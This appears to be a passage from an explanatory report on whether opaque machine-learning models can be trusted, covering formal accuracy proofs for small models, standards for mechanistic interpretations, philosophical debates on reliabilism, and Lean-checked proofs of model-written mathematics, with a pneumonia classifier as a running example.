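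The model is equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a shorter proof leaves more unchecked and has to assume the worst about it. The last two rows show how much this can lower the guarantee. Suppose that for odd numbers, one part of the model adds 10 to a score and another subtracts 10, while neither changes the score for even numbers. Their combined effect is always 0. But a proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 from the first (an even number) and −10 from the second (an odd one), a combination that no number can produce. Adding the parts in a way that accounts for which of them vary together raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, with a proof of about the same length.

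The guarantee also measures how good an explanation is. Among equally long proofs that relied on a simplified description of attention, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the description more closely. Anything an explanation leaves out lowers the guarantee, whereas a heat map can look convincing even when it leaves out most of what the model does.

Ordinary testing can measure accuracy about as precisely as this method. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test on 1,000 random sequences has a margin of error of 4.3 points with 95% confidence, while the three-number proof falls 4.6 points short of the true accuracy. But the proof doesn't depend on a random sample, which could be unrepresentative, and it applies to individual sequences. It shows that the model's output is correct on each of the sequences that make up the 95.3%, so those answers can be verified without labels.

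A proof about a model can offer more than any other method in this report, but it requires a formal definition of the right answer. Such definitions exist for "the largest of four numbers" and for many properties of computer programs. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as pneumonia, so the pneumonia model can't be formally proved correct.

### How small errors add up

The other obstacle is size. Even in the one-layer model, the simplified description of attention leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. Attention in this model comes from multiplying several tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

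Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general form. If a simplified description is off by at most e after one layer, the next layer can multiply the error by up to some factor K and add a new error t of its own:

new error ≤ K × e + t.

Suppose each layer can double the error it receives (K = 2) and add up to 0.01 of its own (t = 0.01). The upper limit on the total error is then about 10 after ten layers and about 10,000 after twenty. In the real network most of these errors may cancel, but a proof can't rely on that without an explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical cases instead of worst-case guarantees.

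*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later extended compact proofs to networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rotations into one. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. The paper also used proofs to settle a dispute. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recounts that two earlier teams had published contradictory explanations of the same model, and both had seemed valid. The 2024 paper's explanation gave shorter proofs of higher guaranteed accuracy than the earlier ones, which is an objective reason to prefer it.

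Researchers have had to write each proof by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that breaks down the activations of many layers into one shared set of features. In principle this would work for any model that has a crosscoder, but the errors are still too large to guarantee anything about a whole model, even one with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The method does give meaningful guarantees within some single layers. One source of error is that several features act on the same unit at once. The strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total on average, and the team could train crosscoders in which it accounted for 60% and which reconstructed the activations almost as accurately.

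Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how far such stand-in networks can depart from the layer they are meant to explain when synonyms replace words in the input. The stand-ins matched later layers less closely. Most published interpretations of large language models describe such a stand-in, so a prediction based on one can fail because the stand-in no longer matches the model.

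### What would make an interpretation count as a test

Outside such toy models, researchers have no agreed way to tell a good mechanistic explanation from a merely plausible one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on mathematical principles. Several position papers from 2026 propose standards.

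Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an interpretation can serve as an evaluation of a model if it meets three conditions. It must be falsifiable, so that some experiment could show it to be wrong. It must be reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up in repeated runs and under small changes to the input. And it must predict how the model will behave on inputs that played no part in forming it. They rate four families of methods:

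| | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their output on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three conditions. The ratings are broad judgements. At least one looks too harsh, because Li and colleagues used attention patterns to predict behaviour on new data, though only in small models.

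Lee and colleagues use a translation example to show why prediction matters. In a model's training text, all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and a neuron is active whenever the model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el". The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model is assigning gender by profession, or it might represent "male", in which case it isn't. Both readings fit all the training data and would fit any amount of similar text. They lead to different predictions only for sentences that the training text lacks, such as one about a female doctor.

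Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, examine how researchers get from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. If a probe can read a piece of information from a model's activations, it doesn't follow that the model uses it. If changing a component changes the output, the component matters, but the change alone doesn't establish what it does. They use an example from neuroscience to warn that disabling a component can exaggerate its role. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, yet birds that lose the region permanently recover their song. The brief silencing also disrupts other regions, so it exaggerates what the silenced one does. In language models, an experiment can instead understate what an attention head normally does, because later parts of the model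 partly compensate when researchers disable it, to a degree that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component is thought to perform, and which quantities should and should not change if that is true.

Biderman and colleagues want predictions to come even earlier, before or during training. Developers can already forecast a language model's average error at predicting text from its size and the computing power they plan to use, but no comparable method exists for most properties that users care about. Biderman and colleagues also warn that a successful forecast doesn't prove understanding, since a curve fitted to past models can give accurate forecasts without anyone knowing why.

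These standards are hard to meet in the hospital example. Suppose researchers report that the pneumonia model relies on the texture of the lungs and ignores the metal token that shows which hospital took the image. They would have to say beforehand what should happen when someone moves the token from one image to another, find the same mechanism in a retrained copy, and predict how accurate the model will be in the intensive care unit. Testing the last prediction requires labelled images from the unit. A few dozen might be enough to show that the prediction is wrong, but confirming that the model is right 95% of the time there would take as many images as an ordinary held-out test.

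## Whether a good record justifies belief without an explanation

Suppose the hospital never finds out how its pneumonia model works. It has tested the model on its own patients, and the model was right 95% of the time. When the model outputs "healthy" for a new patient, her doctor has to decide whether that record is enough reason to believe the output. Philosophers disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what counts as a good record.

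### The argument from reliability

Process reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People with good eyesight are justified in believing that there is a chair in front of them, even if they have no idea how the eye works. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the theory to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán has since applied it to machine learning. The argument runs as follows:

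1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. Some opaque models are reliable.
3. People can have good evidence that a model is reliable without knowing how it computes its outputs.
4. Therefore people can be justified in believing an opaque model's outputs, and can show that they are.

Goldman's theory doesn't need the third premise, because it allows a belief to be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) points out that computational reliabilism, by contrast, requires people to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. A hospital needs such reasons anyway, because it has to choose between models.

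Durán and Formanek listed four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) regrouped them into three types of "reliability indicator", none of which requires anyone to trace an output through the network. The first covers technical performance, such as accuracy and the handling of data. The second covers how well the algorithm incorporates established scientific concepts and theories, and the third covers what happens when other people debate, test and try to replicate the results.

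Durán has also changed what he means by "reliable". His earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, treated reliability as a frequency, while the 2025 chapter treats it as a propensity, meaning how often the algorithm would be right over an appropriate range of cases if they came up. A doctor needs to know the propensity because her next patient isn't in the record, but a test can only measure how often the algorithm was right in past cases.

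Computational reliabilists give two main reasons for not demanding an explanation. The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that no person can examine every step of a large computation, so a demand for full transparency would also rule out much of computational science. Durán adds that it is circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it. This second objection seems too strong, because finding that the pneumonia model ignored the lungs would be a good reason to doubt its outputs, even though the finding is about the functions that produced them.

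In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want an interpretation as a means to another goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they should look for any method that achieves that goal. For instance, a hospital can count its model's errors to check whether it makes more for women than for men. But it can do this only for groups it has recorded, and an interpretation might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to check for.

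### A face classifier with an AUROC of 0.95

Durán doesn't think that high accuracy is enough. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify photographs of faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal". They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions. The network's AUROC was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result wasn't due to memorising. (Durán describes the 0.954 as being right about 95% of the time, but an AUROC isn't an accuracy, and the two can be quite different.)

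Durán argues that this network's output cannot justify believing that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network is. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection to any of the research on them. He therefore considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient for justified belief.

The network can also be rejected on a simpler version of reliabilism, because its record comes from a sample in which about 40% of people were wanted or convicted. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of such people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In that sample, 85% of its "criminal" outputs would be right. In a town where 1% of people have a conviction, only 8% would be right, so these outputs would be unreliable where people wanted to use them.

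The two replies lead to different conclusions if the network's accuracy holds up everywhere. Durán would still withhold belief until someone connected its outputs to an accepted body of knowledge. That is easy for the pneumonia model, since doctors know that pneumonia fills parts of the lung with fluid and that fluid looks white on an X-ray. This explains why an X-ray can reveal pneumonia, but not how the model arrives at its outputs, so Durán's requirement reintroduces the need for some explanation without requiring transparency.

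### Assumptions that nobody can list

Scorzato denies that statistics alone can establish reliability. He argues that any finite set of data fits infinitely many models, which disagree about the next case, so an estimate of a model's error rests on assumptions that the data can't fully confirm. People can assess those assumptions only if they can state them. They can't do this for a neural network, because its behaviour may depend on details of training, including the arbitrary starting weights, that nobody has reduced to a few rules. Scorzato compares a good record by itself to a crazy theory that nobody would accept just because it correctly predicted the result of a national lottery.

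He calls a model interpretable if it has few enough assumptions for people to state and examine them, even if nobody can follow every step. Most predictions in physics also come from computers carrying out millions of operations that nobody follows, but a few equations determine all of those operations.

A reliabilist can answer that established science has the same problem. Scorzato himself notes that Newton's laws passed tests for more than two centuries before anyone discovered that they don't always hold, and he describes the difference between neural networks and traditional models as one of degree. The hospital's test also assumes random sampling, independent cases, accurate labels and a model that played no part in choosing the images, but it assumes nothing about the network's weights.

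That answer works as long as the population stays the same, but Scorzato's objection has more force when something changes. A traditional model usually specifies which measurable features it depends on, so people can tell when a new case falls outside its scope and withhold the prediction. The hospital has no such list for its network. If it buys a new scanner, it can't tell from the old test whether the change matters. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds and scored almost the same until the images changed, which is evidence for Scorzato's claim about hidden details.

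### Thermometers and mathematicians

People rely on many things they can't explain, including instruments and experts. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that trust in a neural network can't rest on the same grounds.

Some instruments work by a physical process that people can rely on before they can explain it. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone knew about pH, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody could yet explain how lenses bend light. Such a process is the same each time. Mercury, for example, expands when heated, whatever anyone believes about it. People can therefore rely on the instrument within the conditions where they have found it to work. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure. People trust them because they know which mathematical principles the procedure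 applies and when those principles hold. Duede argues that a neural network has neither kind of support, because its output comes from a learned function rather than a law of nature, and nobody knows what principles the function applies.

Trust in experts works differently again. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician says it is true and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Reputation and review are good reasons for belief only because a proof exists and someone has assessed it. Even if a neural network had reasons for its outputs, its opacity would prevent anyone from assessing them, so this kind of trust would have no basis.

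The comparison with instruments is less one-sided than Duede suggests. Physical laws connect a patient's lungs to the brightness values in her X-ray. The weaker step is the learned one, from those values to "pneumonia". A reliabilist could say that the hospital should test where that step works, as the alchemists did with litmus paper. This is reasonable, but far more conditions could affect a network that reads images than affect litmus paper, and nobody would think to vary some of them.

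Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but that the justification must be of a new kind. He suggests it may come from observing and experimenting on the models, although he grants that current techniques often fail to provide it.

### Which cases a record belongs to

The premise that some opaque models are reliable doesn't specify the cases on which they are reliable. The doctor who believes the output "healthy" can be described as using a neural network, using this particular model, or using this model on a bedside X-ray of an elderly woman. Each description refers to a different process with its own success rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem, and it closely resembles the problem of choosing a reference class for a confidence score.

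Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argues that reliabilists need a method for choosing the range of cases over which to measure reliability. Buijsman proposes counting only inputs similar to the actual one, and only cases that lead to the same belief. The pneumonia model would produce an output even for a photograph of a cat, so over all possible images it would nearly always be wrong. Buijsman's local range excludes such images and separates "healthy" outputs from "pneumonia" outputs, which have different error rates.

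The answer depends on what counts as similar. Vandenburgh points out that if a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, her X-ray would look almost the same to a doctor, but the two images could differ greatly pixel by pixel. Conversely, altering a single pixel can sometimes change a network's output. A useful measure of similarity would have to be based on the features that affect whether the model is right, and nobody knows which features those are when the model is opaque.

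Several well-known failures involved systems used outside the conditions in which they had earned a good record. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system included software that had worked on the Ariane 4. The new rocket had a higher horizontal velocity, which produced a value above 32,767, the largest the software could store as a 16-bit number. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, also did much better in the United States than in South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

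A record drawn from the right patients can still cover the wrong conditions. Durán cites a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care those patients had received, whereas doctors expected the model to compare patients who received the same care. A doctor who sent patients with asthma home because of the rating would withhold the treatment that may have kept their risk low.

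Humphreys objects to reliabilism on different grounds, arguing that one serious enough error can destroy a program's claim to reliability, even if it barely affects the error rate. For example, a face recognition program with an excellent record might identify the wrong person as a murderer. Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. He gives the failure of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example, since formal verification of the software would have caught the fault.

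This reply suits the rocket better than the face recognition program. A program can satisfy every available indicator and still make a rare, terrible mistake on an ordinary case. The hospital can partly allow for this by weighing errors by the harm they do as well as counting them. But Durán defines reliability only by how often outputs are true, so the weighing has to be added separately.

### Correct outputs that could easily have been wrong

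Vandenburgh accepts that a reliable model can justify belief, but argues that trusting an output without further inquiry requires knowledge. He illustrates the difference with an old example in which someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and it happens to be 8:14. The belief is true, and clocks are generally reliable, but the person doesn't know the time.

Many philosophers explain what is missing with a condition called safety. A belief is safe if it is true in every similar situation in which the person would still hold it. The belief about the clock isn't safe because a minute later it would have been the same belief, and false. Vandenburgh's argument then has three steps:

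1. People should treat an output as settled only if they are in a position to know that it is correct.
2. Knowledge requires safety.
3. A model can have an excellent record and still give unsafe outputs.

His main example for the third step is a COVID-19 detector that other researchers had studied. Its training images of healthy and infected patients came from different collections, and the two sets differed in how much space they showed above the shoulders. If the model relies on that space, a correct output of "COVID" could easily have been wrong, since a healthy patient with the same positioning would have received it too. When the researchers generated images that combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of infected patients, the model did worse.

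A model can be safe even if it uses irrelevant features. Vandenburgh illustrates this with a toy model that receives two numbers, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and has to report the value of x. The model computes x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the result is 1.3, and an explanation would correctly show that y contributed to it, although y is irrelevant to the task. But the model is right for every possible input, so its outputs are safe. A suspicious heat map is therefore a reason to look for failures in similar cases, but it isn't itself a failure.

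Safety depends on which errors could easily happen where people use the model, so a model doesn't have to withstand every possible trick. People can know a barn when they see one, even though their eyesight would fail them in another region full of fake barns that look real from the road. Similarly, the outputs of a detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 are safe in a hospital that never treats SARS patients, but unsafe in one that often does.

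Reliabilists can reply that if a model fails in situations that could easily arise, some of them will arise, and the failures will lower its record in that hospital. Vandenburgh cites this view, on which relying on odd features is a problem only if it leads to errors in practice. He may disagree with it less than he seems to, because he suggests that a situation counts as nearby if its probability is above some threshold. In the hospital's test, 25 of the 900 "healthy" outputs were wrong, or 2.8%. If the threshold is 1%, none of the model's "healthy" outputs are safe, including the 875 correct ones, but if it is 5%, they may all be. On this reading, safety again depends on an error rate in some group of patients, and on a threshold that he doesn't specify.

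The first step of the argument is also open to question. In a court case, it seems wrong to hold a bus company liable for a crash just because it runs 80% of the city's buses. Doctors, by contrast, often act without knowing. If a patient is very likely to have pneumonia, a doctor may prescribe antibiotics while waiting for further results. The safety condition fits the decision to stop investigating better than it fits the decision to start treatment.

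### The people who use an output and the people it affects

Schmidt and Blatt object that computational reliabilism assesses the wrong process, because the process that produces a belief includes the person who reads the output. In their example, a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A new user may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another, so testing the model alone doesn't establish how reliable a user's beliefs will be.

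They also argue that the required reliability rises with the stakes. The robot can map radiation for police officers searching a suspected bomb laboratory, where a false belief could be fatal. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this may overlook contamination of another kind. A success rate good enough for finding doors may be far too low for this map.

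Most users can't assess this themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to test the system together with its users. They argue that certifiers need a description of the system's main components, the problems its developers foresee and the measures they have taken. This qualifies the claim that transparency isn't needed, because even if a patient may not need an explanation of her result, somebody has to know enough about the system to work out where it might fail.

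A separate objection is moral. Vandenburgh cites Andrew Smart and his colleagues (2020) for the view that people can reasonably expect a decision about something as important as medical care to rest on features relevant to their own case, and expect someone to be accountable for it. On this view, a hospital that refuses a patient treatment because of an opaque model may wrong her even if the model has an excellent record and the refusal is medically correct.

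A reliabilist can accept this, because computational reliabilism is a theory about when people may believe an output, and a justified belief doesn't always justify acting on it. But whether to believe an output and whether to act on it are hard to separate in practice. Vandenburgh notes that much of the moral criticism of algorithms stems from criticism of how well they work, so a moral standard can't replace an account of when people may believe an algorithm's output.

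### Suggestions that somebody else tests

People can often check a model's output in another way, so they don't have to decide whether to believe the model, as all these disputes assume they must. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes such cases using an old distinction from the philosophy of science. How scientists come up with an idea belongs to the context of discovery, and what supports the idea belongs to the context of justification. For example, a hypothesis suggested by a dream can only be supported by experiments. Duede argues that opacity is a problem when a model's output is itself the claim that needs support, and harmless when the output only suggests what to investigate.

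His clearest example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected that a number called the signature, which comes from a knot's algebra, was related to the knot's geometry. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right for about 78% of knots, compared with 25% by chance. Three of the measurements accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians used these three to formulate a conjecture, found knots that violated it, revised it and proved the revised version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the network's errors don't weaken the theorem.

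In Duede's other example, a network predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers then found three known physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. These quantities gave geophysicists a way to improve the theory, which they could then test like any other. A city that used the network's forecasts to decide which districts to evacuate would instead have to rely on the network itself.

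Scorzato makes a similar exception for models that propose candidate drugs or materials for people to test. Reliability then depends on the independent test, and the model only speeds up the search.

### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematical proofs allow an especially strong check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a program introduced in 2013, reduces the problem by checking proofs mechanically. It works roughly like this:

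1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or a model writes a proof in the same language.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

De Moura (2026), who created Lean, notes in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it independently. He mentions two mathematicians who solved a problem with a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. People can believe this proof without knowing how often ChatGPT gets proofs right, because a proof is just as good however it was produced, even if a program chose its characters at random.

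Checking a proof doesn't require understanding it either. In 2020, Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked for help with one of his theorems because he still had "some small lingering doubts" about the proof. According to de Moura, a team verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections and without fully understanding it.

People still have to trust the checker's kernel, but it is a small program that applies rules people wrote and can inspect. It therefore meets Duede's standard for instruments that carry out a known procedure, and people have the explanation for the checker that they lack for the language model.

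The kernel establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. In Lean, for example, division of whole numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0, and the kernel will accept a proof that 1/2 + 1/2 = 0. The proof is valid, but someone who meant ordinary fractions has proved the wrong thing. A mistaken definition can cause the same problem less obviously. For instance, if no objects fit the definition, any claim about all such objects is true.

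The risk is greater when a model also writes the formal statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and proves it, while a separate checker verifies each step. The checker covers the proof but not the translation, so someone who understands the problem has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so reading them still takes much less work than checking the proof by hand.

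### Proofs from a model that often fails

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. Without that number, nobody could calculate the model's success rate, although readers don't need that rate to judge a solution that has a formal proof.

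A much larger release followed on October 6, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), an article by Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn research. The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. A diagnostic model with that success rate would be useless, but the failures are no reason to doubt a proof that the kernel has accepted.

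The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. Readers of the other 400 or so have to check the arguments themselves, wait for someone else to do it, or rely on the model's record.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reports in the same article. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only the errors found within a day, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate. Formal proof protects well against such mistakes, because the kernel would reject a step that changed a plus to a minus without justification. But if the formal statement itself had the wrong sign and was still provable, the kernel would accept the proof.

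### When no check comes in time

A doctor cannot verify a pneumonia diagnosis the way Lean's kernel verifies a proof, and the patient needs a decision today. Other tests, such as a CT scan, take time, expose her to more radiation and have their own error rates. Waiting to see whether she recovers without treatment would provide evidence too late to guide that decision. Forecasts present the same problem. People can check with complete confidence whether a predicted aftershock or hurricane occurred, but only after they have had to decide whether to stay or leave.

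Partial checks can also miss the errors that matter most. Scorzato notes that independent checks of a model's suggestions don't help when people need to know how much the model has missed. Suppose the hospital orders a CT scan for each of the 100 patients whose output was "pneumonia". Accurate scans would reveal the 25 false alarms and spare those patients unnecessary antibiotics. But the 25 patients with undetected pneumonia are among the 900 whose output was "healthy". To find all of them, the hospital would have to scan those 900 patients too, which would make the model unnecessary.
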